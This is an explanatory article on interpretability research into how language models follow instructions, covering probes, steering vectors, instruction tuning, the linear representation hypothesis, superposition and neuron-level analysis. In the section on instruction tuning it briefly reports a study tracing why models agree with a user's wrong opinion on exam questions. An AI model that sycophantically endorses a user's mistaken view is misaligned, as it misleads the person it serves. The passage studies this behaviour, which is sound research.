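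Attempts to replicate the findings on other models have had mixed results. Nanda's group confirmed several of them on Qwen 3.6 27B, including the multilingual results, but not those on planned rhymes or arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to errors in the replication or to the model being weaker. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, even after the author increased the number of text sequences used to compute it from 30 to 150. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so the result may not generalize to current models, but it is a reason not to assume that the lens works on every transformer.

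Nanda's group found a more specific reason for doubt in two-step questions. To name the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could first identify France and then retrieve Paris. In Qwen, swapping the direction for the intermediate country changed the answer, but swapping the direction for the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the directions for "France" and "Paris" are closely related. If so, swapping the country's direction would also partly swap the capital's, and the changed answer would not show that the model takes two steps.

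Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the intermediate concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked only because that swap contained part of the answer. If so, swapping the concept and swapping the answer should have taken effect at the same depth. They made the swaps at different depths and found that the concept swap took effect earlier in the model, by a median of about 17 per cent. This is good evidence that a later operation in Claude uses the intermediate concept, but the question is still open for Qwen.

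## Whether there is one mechanism for following instructions

A user can ask a model to give an antonym, answer in French, keep to 50 words, or write its reply in JSON, a data format that software can read. The model might follow all these instructions through one general mechanism, such as a direction in activation space that represents complying with whatever the user asked, or through a separate skill for each kind of instruction. Most researchers who study this question use "instruction" narrowly, to mean a constraint on the reply that a user can add to any request. A short program can often check whether a reply meets such a constraint.

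### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that combined a task, such as writing a CV, with one of five types of constraint. They labelled each reply as compliant or not, then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations before it wrote anything. They call the probe's direction the instruction-following dimension.

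The probe predicted compliance well for tasks it had not seen in training, but not for types of constraint it had not seen. For example, a probe trained on CVs and essays that had to avoid commas would also work for a cover letter with the same rule, but not for one that had to include the word "teamwork". Heo and colleagues conclude that no "global" dimension covers all instructions, so their result gives only limited support for a single mechanism.

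The probe was trained on all five types of constraint together, so part of its success may come from identifying the type. Suppose a model includes a required word 90 per cent of the time but keeps to a word limit only 40 per cent of the time. A probe that only distinguishes these two constraints could predict success for the first and failure for the second. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for always predicting success. Such a probe would work on new tasks but fail on new constraints, which is the pattern Heo and colleagues found.

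Moving the activations along the direction raised compliance slightly, but more than random changes did. Heo and colleagues also found that the direction is more closely related to the phrasing of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the constraint.

### A vector for each instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built steering vectors for individual constraints. They took a request $x_i$, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", and a version $x_i^+$ that also asks for valid JSON. At the last token of each prompt they recorded the residual vector $h_l$ at layer $l$, and averaged the differences over $N$ requests:

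$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i)\big), \qquad u_l = \frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

Averaging removes most of what is specific to Messi and leaves a direction $u_l$ for JSON. To steer a new run, they added a multiple of $u_l$ at one layer and every token position. For format instructions, they chose the multiple that brings the activation's component along $u_l$ to its average with the instruction present. If prompts that ask for JSON average 5 along this direction and the current vector has 2, they add 3.

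Without a format instruction in the prompt, four models met the constraint by chance about 10 per cent of the time, and steering raised this to about 30 per cent. With the instruction in the prompt, they complied 60 to 90 per cent of the time, and steering noticeably improved compliance in two of the four. So the vectors carry usable information about the instruction, but steering with them only partly replaces the written instruction.

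Steering can adjust length more gradually. A vector for brevity cut a film plot written by Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, from 324 words to 81 at a strength of 20 and to 23 at a strength of 40. Too much steering can make a model repeat itself or write nonsense. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) therefore adjusts the strength at each step of the reply.

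Stolfo and colleagues' method failed on instructions to leave out a certain word. Adding the vector computed from those instructions made the word more likely, so they instead computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it, which had the intended effect. Models can often leave out a word when the prompt tells them to, so the average difference at the last token must miss part of how they do it. The method also failed to capture instructions to end with a particular sentence, because averaging mixed together the different sentences that the prompts asked for.

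These results show that one method works for many instructions, but not that the model has one mechanism for following them, since each format and each required word needed its own vector. To impose two constraints at once, Stolfo and colleagues added two vectors at different layers.

### The case for separate skills

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) argue against a universal mechanism. They cite both studies above as evidence for a dedicated instruction-following dimension, although Heo and colleagues reject a global dimension and Stolfo and colleagues compute a separate vector for each instruction. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers imply.

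Rocchetti and Ferrara used nine tasks, which ranged from character counts and JSON to topic, sentiment and formality. They trained probes to tell whether a reply meets the prompt's constraint, with one specialist probe for each task and one general probe for all nine together. Accuracy, averaged over layers, token positions and types of probe, included these figures:

| Probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
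|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Word count | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The general probe is 4 to 8 points below the average specialist, but it beats the topic specialist in every model and the sentiment specialist in Llama. A single probe also has a harder task than nine separate ones, so a gap of this size does not rule out a shared signal.

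The transfer tests are more informative. Most specialist probes did poorly on other tasks, and those that transferred did so mainly to related ones. In Llama, the topic probe reached 78 to 87 per cent on sentiment and on leaving out a word. If all the probes had found the same compliance signal, each should have worked on nearly every task.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed from the activations every direction that a linear probe for one task could use, and measured how much the probe for another task suffered:

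$$D = \frac{a - a'}{a - 0.5}$$

Here $a$ is the second probe's accuracy before the removal and $a'$ is its accuracy afterwards. A fall from 90 to 70 per cent gives 0.5, because the probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Most pairs of tasks barely affected each other, and when one task did depend on another, the reverse was often not true. Removing the general probe's directions barely lowered the specialist probes' accuracy. The test changes only what a probe receives. Rocchetti and Ferrara call it causal, but they did not let the model continue from the altered activations, so it cannot show which information the model needs to comply.

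Some components matter for almost every task, but they seem to support coherent output of any kind rather than instruction-following in particular. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a few "universal heads", typically in the first two layers. Without them, models often produce repetitive or degenerate text. Removing one such head made Llama 3.1 8B give every option in multiple-choice questions an extremely low probability.

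### Can compliance be read before the reply?

Unlike Heo and colleagues, Rocchetti and Ferrara could not predict compliance before the first word of the reply. Their probes scored near 50 per cent on the template markers between the prompt and the reply. Scores rose sharply once the reply began, reached 85 to 95 per cent within it, and peaked at the marker that ends it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

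The design of their dataset guaranteed this result at those markers. The replies came from a fixed collection of texts by four models and from existing corpora, and the models under study only read them. For incorrect examples, Rocchetti and Ferrara paired a prompt with a reply that was correct for a different prompt. A request for a 5-word sentence might appear once with a 5-word reply and once with a 20-word reply. Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so the vectors before the reply are identical in the two cases. A probe must therefore give both cases the same label, and it gets exactly one of them right.

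So this experiment provides no evidence against planning. Heo and colleagues labelled each model's own replies, which can depend on the internal state the prompt produces. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that activations encode whether a text fits a request, but whether a model uses this information to correct its own reply remains untested.

### Representing a task and predicting success

Neither study measured how the model represents the instruction itself. A probe for the task has to distinguish the instruction "state its antonym" from "state its comparative form", while a probe for success has to predict which adjectives the model will get right when the instruction is always "state its antonym". If a model gives the right antonym for "small" but not for "taciturn", the success probe could work by detecting rare adjectives, without any information about the instruction.

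A model can therefore represent a task perfectly and still fail at it. Bigoulaeva and colleagues allow for this by using one score that counts only correct answers and another, instructional accuracy, that also counts wrong answers of the right kind. A model that answers "green" when asked for a flamingo's typical colour has followed the instruction but lacks the fact. A model can also have the knowledge a task requires but fail to follow the instruction. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) studies this case by giving small models instructions that conflict with the usual goal of a task they can do.

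This weakens the arguments on both sides of the dispute. A direction that predicts success everywhere might reflect the model's confidence and have nothing to do with instructions. And a model could route all instructions through the same mechanism even if no single direction predicts whether the result will be right.

After finding attention heads whose output names the task, Yang and colleagues looked for similar heads in more complex tasks. When the task was to name the capital of the country where a park lies, they identified one set of heads for "country" and another for "capital city". For programming problems, they found heads whose output names Python or JavaScript. The model may use the same kind of step each time but carry it out with different heads, which would fall between one mechanism and a collection of unrelated skills.

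### What instruction tuning changes

Much of what a tuned model uses to follow instructions is already present in the base model. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that the base, fine-tuned and preference-trained versions of OLMo-2 all form instruction vectors whose effects are stronger in combination. In the tuned versions, these effects spread over more combinations of layers. They also argue that only tuning enables the vectors to select circuits, but their evidence for circuit selection is correlational.

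Base models can also use signals that they are poor at producing themselves. Stolfo and colleagues took format vectors from tuned Gemma 2 models and added them to the base versions, which then followed format instructions more often. In the 2-billion-parameter model, these vectors worked better than vectors computed from the base model itself. Davidson and colleagues later found the same with function vectors.

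Tuning can strengthen existing heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why models agree with a user's wrong opinion on exam questions. The heads involved already have this role in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but in the tuned version the ten strongest early heads have more than twice the effect (0.116 compared with 0.051 on a normalised scale). Agreeing with an opinion differs from following an instruction, but both require a phrase in the prompt to influence the answer.

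To find out which weights carry the change, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied the weights of single heads or neurons from a tuned model into its base version and kept the prompt the same. They used a steering vector of the kind Stolfo and colleagues built as a reference, and measured how closely the model's state at one layer matched it. If $F$ is this similarity, the effect of component $c$ on a prompt is:

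$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the component accounts for a fifth of the difference. Sun and colleagues describe a sequence in which early components supply information about the instruction, heads in the middle layers combine and route it, and later components turn it into text. Different instructions share this sequence but use partly different components.

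The method somewhat favours early sources, because a component above the reference layer cannot change the state at that layer. Sun and colleagues have to identify later components by their effect on next-token probabilities instead. The score also rises with similarity to one vector, which a transplant could increase without making the model follow the instruction.

*How Instruction-Tuning Imparts Length Control* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2025), an earlier study, places the main changes near the output. Rocchetti and Ferrara asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences of three to nine words. In English, the tuned model was off by less than a tenth of a word on average, while the base model wrote about 35 words too many. They then calculated how much each layer's attention heads and MLP raised the score of every token the model wrote. They averaged these amounts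 over the reply, counting tokens within the length limit as positive and tokens beyond it as negative. From about layer 24 of 32, the attention heads had increasingly positive values in the tuned model and low or negative values in the base model.

The calculation itself could produce this contrast. For example, a head might add 1 to the score of every token in both models when the limit is five words. If the tuned model writes five words, the head's average is 1. If the base model writes 40 words of one token each, five steps count as positive and 35 as negative, so the average is −0.75. The head does the same thing in both models, so a negative value shows that the reply was too long, but not that the head caused it.

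Other accounts differ on how much tuning changes the model. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) summarises work by Lin and colleagues, who found that tuning mostly shifts the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the knowledge comes from the base model. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found larger changes inside the model. Attention heads come to pick up relationships relevant to the instruction, and MLP representations rotate towards user-oriented tasks. Both can be true, since a change in the middle layers may affect only a few words of the output.

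### An instruction against a pattern

A conversation can pull a model in two directions, because training on text also makes it continue patterns. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to answer every question with "USA", for example, and then inserted between 1 and 50 earlier replies in which the assistant had answered "EU". They tested 13 models on fixed replies like this one and on tasks that require full replies, such as translating each question into Russian after a series of French translations. The rates at which some of the models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths of conversation, were as follows:

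| Model | Fixed replies | Full replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

The often-quoted range of 1 to 99 per cent therefore applies only to fixed replies, and the range for full replies is 4 to 70 per cent. Results on general benchmarks did not predict which models would resist in the fixed-reply case.

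Two further conditions, tested on three models, help explain the difference. When models had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", they gave in about as easily as with fixed replies. When they had to write a few sentences about a random animal and could ignore the question, they resisted at least as well as on the full-reply tasks. So the variety of the earlier replies seems to matter more than whether the model has to read the question.

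Camassa and Shiller suggest that repeated single words trigger induction heads, which copy what followed the same text earlier, while models use function vectors for varied text. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not look inside any model. One could test it by removing induction heads during such conversations and checking whether the model returns to "USA".

The models' written reasoning suggests other explanations. In one case, Hermes-4 wrote that the user must have meant French and had asked for Russian by mistake, which is an inference about the user's wishes rather than copying. In another, it reasoned that the answer should be "USA" but then answered "EU". Reasoning raised how often it followed fixed-reply instructions from 2 to 68 per cent, so the instruction was still available to the model in many of the conversations where it had followed the pattern without reasoning.

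Preference training also raised the share of full-reply cases in which OLMo 3.1 followed the instruction, from 4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 22 per cent. The final reinforcement learning stage added nothing. Instruction function vectors in OLMo-2 likewise became more effective with preference training and changed little in the last stage. The two results may be linked, but nobody has shown that stronger vectors cause models to follow the instruction more often.

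The models also predicted their own behaviour poorly. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14 per cent of cases but followed it in 93 per cent. Self-reports and probes on activations can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a model "knows" that it will comply.

The content of the instruction mattered most in Claude Opus 4.6. It followed 87 per cent of fixed-reply instructions that agreed with its training, such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", and 6 per cent of those that asked for the opposite. A single mechanism could produce this difference. Suppose every instruction adds the same amount, 2, to the logit of the requested reply, the pattern adds 3 to the competing reply, and training adds 2 to "I love being helpful" in all contexts. If the instruction asks for "I love being helpful", the additions total 4 for that reply and 3 for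 the competing one, so the model follows the instruction. If it asks for "I hate being helpful", they total 2 for that reply and 5 for the competing one, so the model doesn't.

### System messages, users and social authority

Developers set rules for a model in the system message, which is supposed to take priority over the user's message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of incompatible constraints, such as replying in English and replying in French. The models followed 75 to 91 per cent of the constraints when each appeared alone. When the system message contained one constraint and the user's message the other, the models followed the system message's constraint and not the user's in 10 to 46 per cent of cases on average.

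For three of the models, Geng and colleagues then put both constraints in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a *Nature* article and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of experts. The table gives the share of cases in which the higher-ranking source won, out of those where the model satisfied exactly one constraint:

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
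|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

The figures support a narrower claim than Geng and colleagues' conclusion that social hierarchies learned from ordinary text influence models more than system and user roles do. They varied both the order of the constraints and which source stood behind each, so a model that ignored the sources should score about 50 per cent. Claude scored 32 per cent, which means it followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. On system and user roles, Qwen scored 14 per cent, also far from 50, because it followed the user's constraint 86 per cent of the time. The user's message also contained the task, so position may explain some of that preference. Only the appeal to a majority worked as intended in all three models.

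These models are several generations old, but newer work confirms that framing matters. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested 400 phrases such as "This is urgent" on five models and found that the models consistently shifted towards whichever instruction carried the phrase.

Such experiments show which instruction the model follows, but not where in the model the other one is lost. When Qwen doesn't follow the system message, attention heads may never have carried its constraint to the reply, or they may have carried both constraints and later layers gave the user's more weight. Patching could distinguish these cases, because if the system message's constraint is still present in usable form where the reply begins, copying the vector from that position into a neutral prompt should make the model follow the constraint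 there.

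## Why English phrases do not map linearly onto parameters

In the example of Claude and "I love being helpful", the instruction, the pattern and the training each added a fixed number to a total. Treating English phrases the same way assumes that each phrase makes a fixed contribution to the reply, that these contributions add up, and that each phrase has its own set of weights. These three claims need separate evidence.

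The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept such as "French" corresponds to a direction, or a small linear subspace, in the model's activations, which are the vectors it computes. Additivity is a claim about effects. If adding one vector makes a reply French and adding another makes it brief, adding both should produce the sum of their separate effects. A third claim, about parameters, is that a fixed linear map leads from a phrase to the weights that handle it. A model could represent every concept as a direction without having such a map.

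To make the claim about parameters exact, let $\phi(p)$ list how often each word occurs in a phrase $p$, and let $u(p)$ contain one number for each of the model's parameters. That number could measure how much the model relies on the parameter when it follows the phrase, or how far the parameter would have to move to have the same effect as typing the phrase. If the claim is right, a single matrix $M$ produces $u(p)$ for every phrase, and a fixed vector $r$ turns $u(p)$ into the score $s(p)$ of a possible reply, up to a constant $c$:

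$$u(p) = M\,\phi(p) = \sum_w n_w(p)\,m_w, \qquad s(p) = r\cdot u(p) + c$$

Here $n_w(p)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in $p$, and $m_w$ is the column of $M$ for that word. The matrix would be a dictionary from English to weights, with one entry per word, and the weights for "state its antonym" would be the sum of three entries.

The claim is non-trivial only because $\phi$ breaks phrases into words. If $\phi$ had a separate entry for every complete phrase, $M$ could list the right result for each one, and any behaviour would count as linear. But such a list wouldn't cover the new phrases that users type all the time.

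A dictionary from English phrases to parameters can work only if each phrase is the sum of its words, each word contributes the same thing in every context, those contributions add up at the output, and each phrase has its own weights.

### The same words in a different order

"Answer in French, not German" and "Answer in German, not French" contain the same words, once each. Their counts are therefore identical, and so are the results:

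$$M\phi(p_1) - M\phi(p_2) = M\big(\phi(p_1) - \phi(p_2)\big) = M\cdot 0 = 0$$

The two instructions produce the same sum for any choice of $M$, so a nonlinear step after the sum would also give the same output for both. Any model that follows both instructions correctly must use something other than a sum over words.

One repair is to give $\phi$ a separate entry for each combination of word and position. The dictionary can then assign a positive contribution to a French reply when "French" is the third word and a negative one when it is the fifth, which handles both instructions correctly. But each word's contribution is still independent of the other words.

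### Always, never, include and omit

Consider four instructions about whether a reply should contain examples:

| | "include examples" | "omit examples" |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" | Examples | No examples |
| "Never" | No examples | Examples |

Each word keeps its position throughout, so positions cannot distinguish anything here that the words don't. Let $a_A$ and $a_N$ be the contributions of "always" and "never", let $b_I$ and $b_O$ be those of "include" and "omit", and let $c$ cover everything else. The model gives examples if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. To get all four cases right, the numbers would have to satisfy:

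$$\begin{aligned}
a_A + b_I + c &> t && \text{(always include)}\\
a_N + b_O + c &> t && \text{(never omit)}\\
a_A + b_O + c &\le t && \text{(always omit)}\\
a_N + b_I + c &\le t && \text{(never include)}
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the top two lines gives $a_A + a_N + b_I + b_O + 2c > 2t$. Adding the bottom two gives the same sum, but at most $2t$. Both cannot be true, so no additive score with a threshold fits the table.

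A very small nonlinear step is enough to solve the problem. Let $x$ be 1 for "always" and −1 for "never", and let $y$ be 1 for "include" and −1 for "omit". Two neurons that replace negative numbers with zero can compute:

$$z = \sigma(x + y - 1) + \sigma(-x - y - 1)$$

The result is 1 for "always include" and "never omit" and 0 for "always omit" and "never include". The proof rules out one description of how the model follows these instructions. It doesn't limit which instructions the model can follow, because a transformer's MLPs can easily compute this function.

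The proof also assumes that the contributions add up at the output. Without that assumption, a linear map from words to parameters can still exist, but it isn't useful. Suppose "always" and "include" each raise a certain weight by 1, and "never" and "omit" each lower it by 1. "Always include" then changes the weight by 2, "never omit" changes it by −2, and the other two combinations leave it unchanged. The rule "give examples if the change is above 1 or below −1" gets every case right. The map is linear, but the nonlinear rule accounts for how the words combine. "Omit" has a dictionary entry, −1, but we can't tell from it what the word does, because "omit" leads to examples after "never" and to none after "always". Every transformer has a harmless map of this sort at its input, the embedding matrix.

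Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that instruction vectors from two layers can interact, producing a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector computed from instructions to leave out a word made that word more likely to appear.

### Why probes and steering work anyway

Linear probes and steering vectors work even though the route from words to replies is so nonlinear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the properties that researchers have found a single vector to predict, and reports that moving activations along such vectors reliably changes the matching behaviour. Linear methods can be expected to work partly because much of a network consists of matrix multiplications, which handle directions with little distortion. The rescaling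 steps also change a vector's length but largely preserve its direction, which may lead models to store information in directions.

These successes concern vectors the model has already computed. In the example above, the number $z$ is 1 exactly when the reply should contain examples. A linear probe on $z$ would detect this perfectly, and adding 1 to $z$ would make the model give examples, but no linear map from the words produces $z$. The linear representation hypothesis can therefore hold at the layer where $z$ appears even though there is no dictionary from English to weights.

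Steering has a further explanation. Over a short enough distance, almost any smooth function $f$ looks linear:

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\,\nabla f(h)\cdot v$$

The effect of adding a steering vector to an activation $h$ depends on the slope $\nabla f(h)$ of the output $f(h)$, which varies with $h$ and therefore with the prompt. If $f$ multiplies two entries of the activation, raising the first by 1 adds 2 to the output when the second is 2, and subtracts 1 when the second is −1. A steering vector can therefore work on a set of similar prompts and do the opposite on others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that some features can be approximated by directions whose effects grow steadily over a useful range, but calls the stronger claim, that all features are universal and disentangled directions of this kind, "almost certainly false".

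A probe's success can also be weaker evidence than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that predicted social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Hewitt and Manning's syntax probe also found many grammatical links in a network with random weights, so only the amount by which it does better on a trained network counts as evidence about training.

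### What counts as a linear representation

The linear representation hypothesis has quickly become a common assumption. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that used the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify probes or steering without testing it.

In its strong version, a network represents all its features as directions, and one counterexample refutes it. In its weak version this is true of some features, and nothing can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose to fix the model, the location in it, the feature $f$ and the distribution of test inputs $D$ before making any claim. The model then represents the feature linearly if some matrix $W$ and constant $b$ predict it well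 enough:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(W h_\ell(x) + b,\ f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

For instance, let $x$ range over rephrasings of the antonym and comparative instructions, let $f(x)$ be the task, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' probes were right more than 98 per cent of the time at the instruction's last token, so they meet this condition with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. As with any probe, this accuracy does not show that the model uses the representation.

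Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, studied a small model trained on Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent accuracy in the fourth of seven layers. The model encoded the board linearly in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

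The evidence for linear structure also depends on the test data. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". GloVe embeddings solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one. In language models, a linear map from subject to object fits some relations, such as country and capital, but not others, such as company and chief executive. Merullo and colleagues traced this difference to how often the subject and object occur together in the training data.

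Some features have shapes that a single direction cannot capture. The survey collects these cases:

| Feature | Shape | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, months | Circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | Spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B |
| Periodic table | Spiral | Llama 3 70B |
| Position of a token | Concentric layers | A recurrent network, not a transformer |

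Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. If "the day after" were a fixed vector $d$, adding it seven times to "Monday" would have to return to "Monday", so $7d$, and therefore $d$, would be zero. On a circle, the model can instead reach the next day by rotating a seventh of a full turn. But a circle lies in a plane, and a linear probe can read both coordinates of that plane. The result therefore refutes the idea that each concept has a single direction, but leaves open the broader idea that concepts occupy linear subspaces.

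Researchers also apply the hypothesis more broadly than its theory supports. Lee and colleagues point out that existing proofs cover only the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has explained the difference.

### Many facts in the same weights

Even if a direction in the activations perfectly represented "antonym", finding it would not identify any weights as belonging to the word. A dense model uses every matrix for every token, so weights can belong to a phrase only in the sense that they matter more for it than for other phrases. A single weight can also matter for many phrases.

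A memory with two weights can store two answers without holding either one in a single weight. This memory must return 2 for the input (1, 1) and 6 for the input (1, −1), and it computes an answer by multiplying each entry of the input by a weight and adding the results. The weights (4, −2) give both answers, since 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 + 2 = 6. Raising the first weight to 5 makes both answers wrong, changing them to 3 and 7.

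This kind of storage, in which each fact leaves a small trace in every weight, is called an associative memory. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a transformer's MLP can work as one. The paper gives a formula for setting an MLP's weights to store a chosen list of facts without training, and the resulting MLP works inside a transformer block. The number of parameters needed to store $F$ facts grows as $F\log F$, which is the best possible rate and close to what others have measured in trained language models. The construction proves that dense sharing of weights can be efficient, but not that training arrives at the same arrangement.

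Superposition is the corresponding idea for features. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share them if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

When only the first feature is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron's nonlinearity sets the negative readings to zero, which makes all three exactly right. When the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. The arrangement therefore works well if features are rarely active at the same time.

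*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the requirement that a model store features as directions from the requirement that later layers can read them linearly. Even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is therefore compatible with many features sharing the same neurons, and in a network that stores features this way, each weight would be involved in many of them.

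### Can researchers read single neurons?

The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition is distinct from polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated things. A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, for example when the model's features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For years, researchers took it as settled that most neurons are polysemantic and that superposition is the reason.

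In October 2026, Cammarata argued against both beliefs in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. In that circuit, an image model seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron recovered the car feature from that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the same model's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with model size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

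Cammarata thinks that most neurons which look mixed have grown by "recursive generalization". For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, around 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. According to the essay, these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

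Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected experts to zero on every run raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description, a second model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced it with activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

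Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme that examined neurons' outputs as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, responds to two unrelated topics but has a clear output. It promotes the name "John" both in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote one of the Gospels.

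Facts are spread across many neurons even on this account. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, which is why Shone and Dunlap call facts distributed but still readable.

The strongest reply so far concerns scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token if its prediction error may rise by the same 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model it tested, Goodfire also left untouched the shared expert, which processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from the 7.8 per cent Goodfire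 reported to about 18 per cent.

This reply measures how many neurons take part, not whether each one has a clear meaning, so it does not dispute the 90 per cent figure. But if a large model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token, a phrase cannot be matched to a short list of weights, even when the neurons are readable.

The neuron research also shows where a fixed dictionary does exist. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on:

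$$\Delta h = a_i(h)\,w_i$$

The vector $w_i$ is a column of the MLP's output matrix and is the same for every prompt. In experiments, such vectors steered models about as well as vectors that researchers had trained to steer them. The activation $a_i(h)$, however, depends nonlinearly on the whole prompt up to the current token, so although the weights may contain a fixed vector for "John", no fixed phrase corresponds to it.

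### Finding a fact and changing it

If phrases had their own weights, the best place to change a fact would be where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J can state correctly.

The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP outputs at one token in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Layers that restore much of it supposedly hold the fact.

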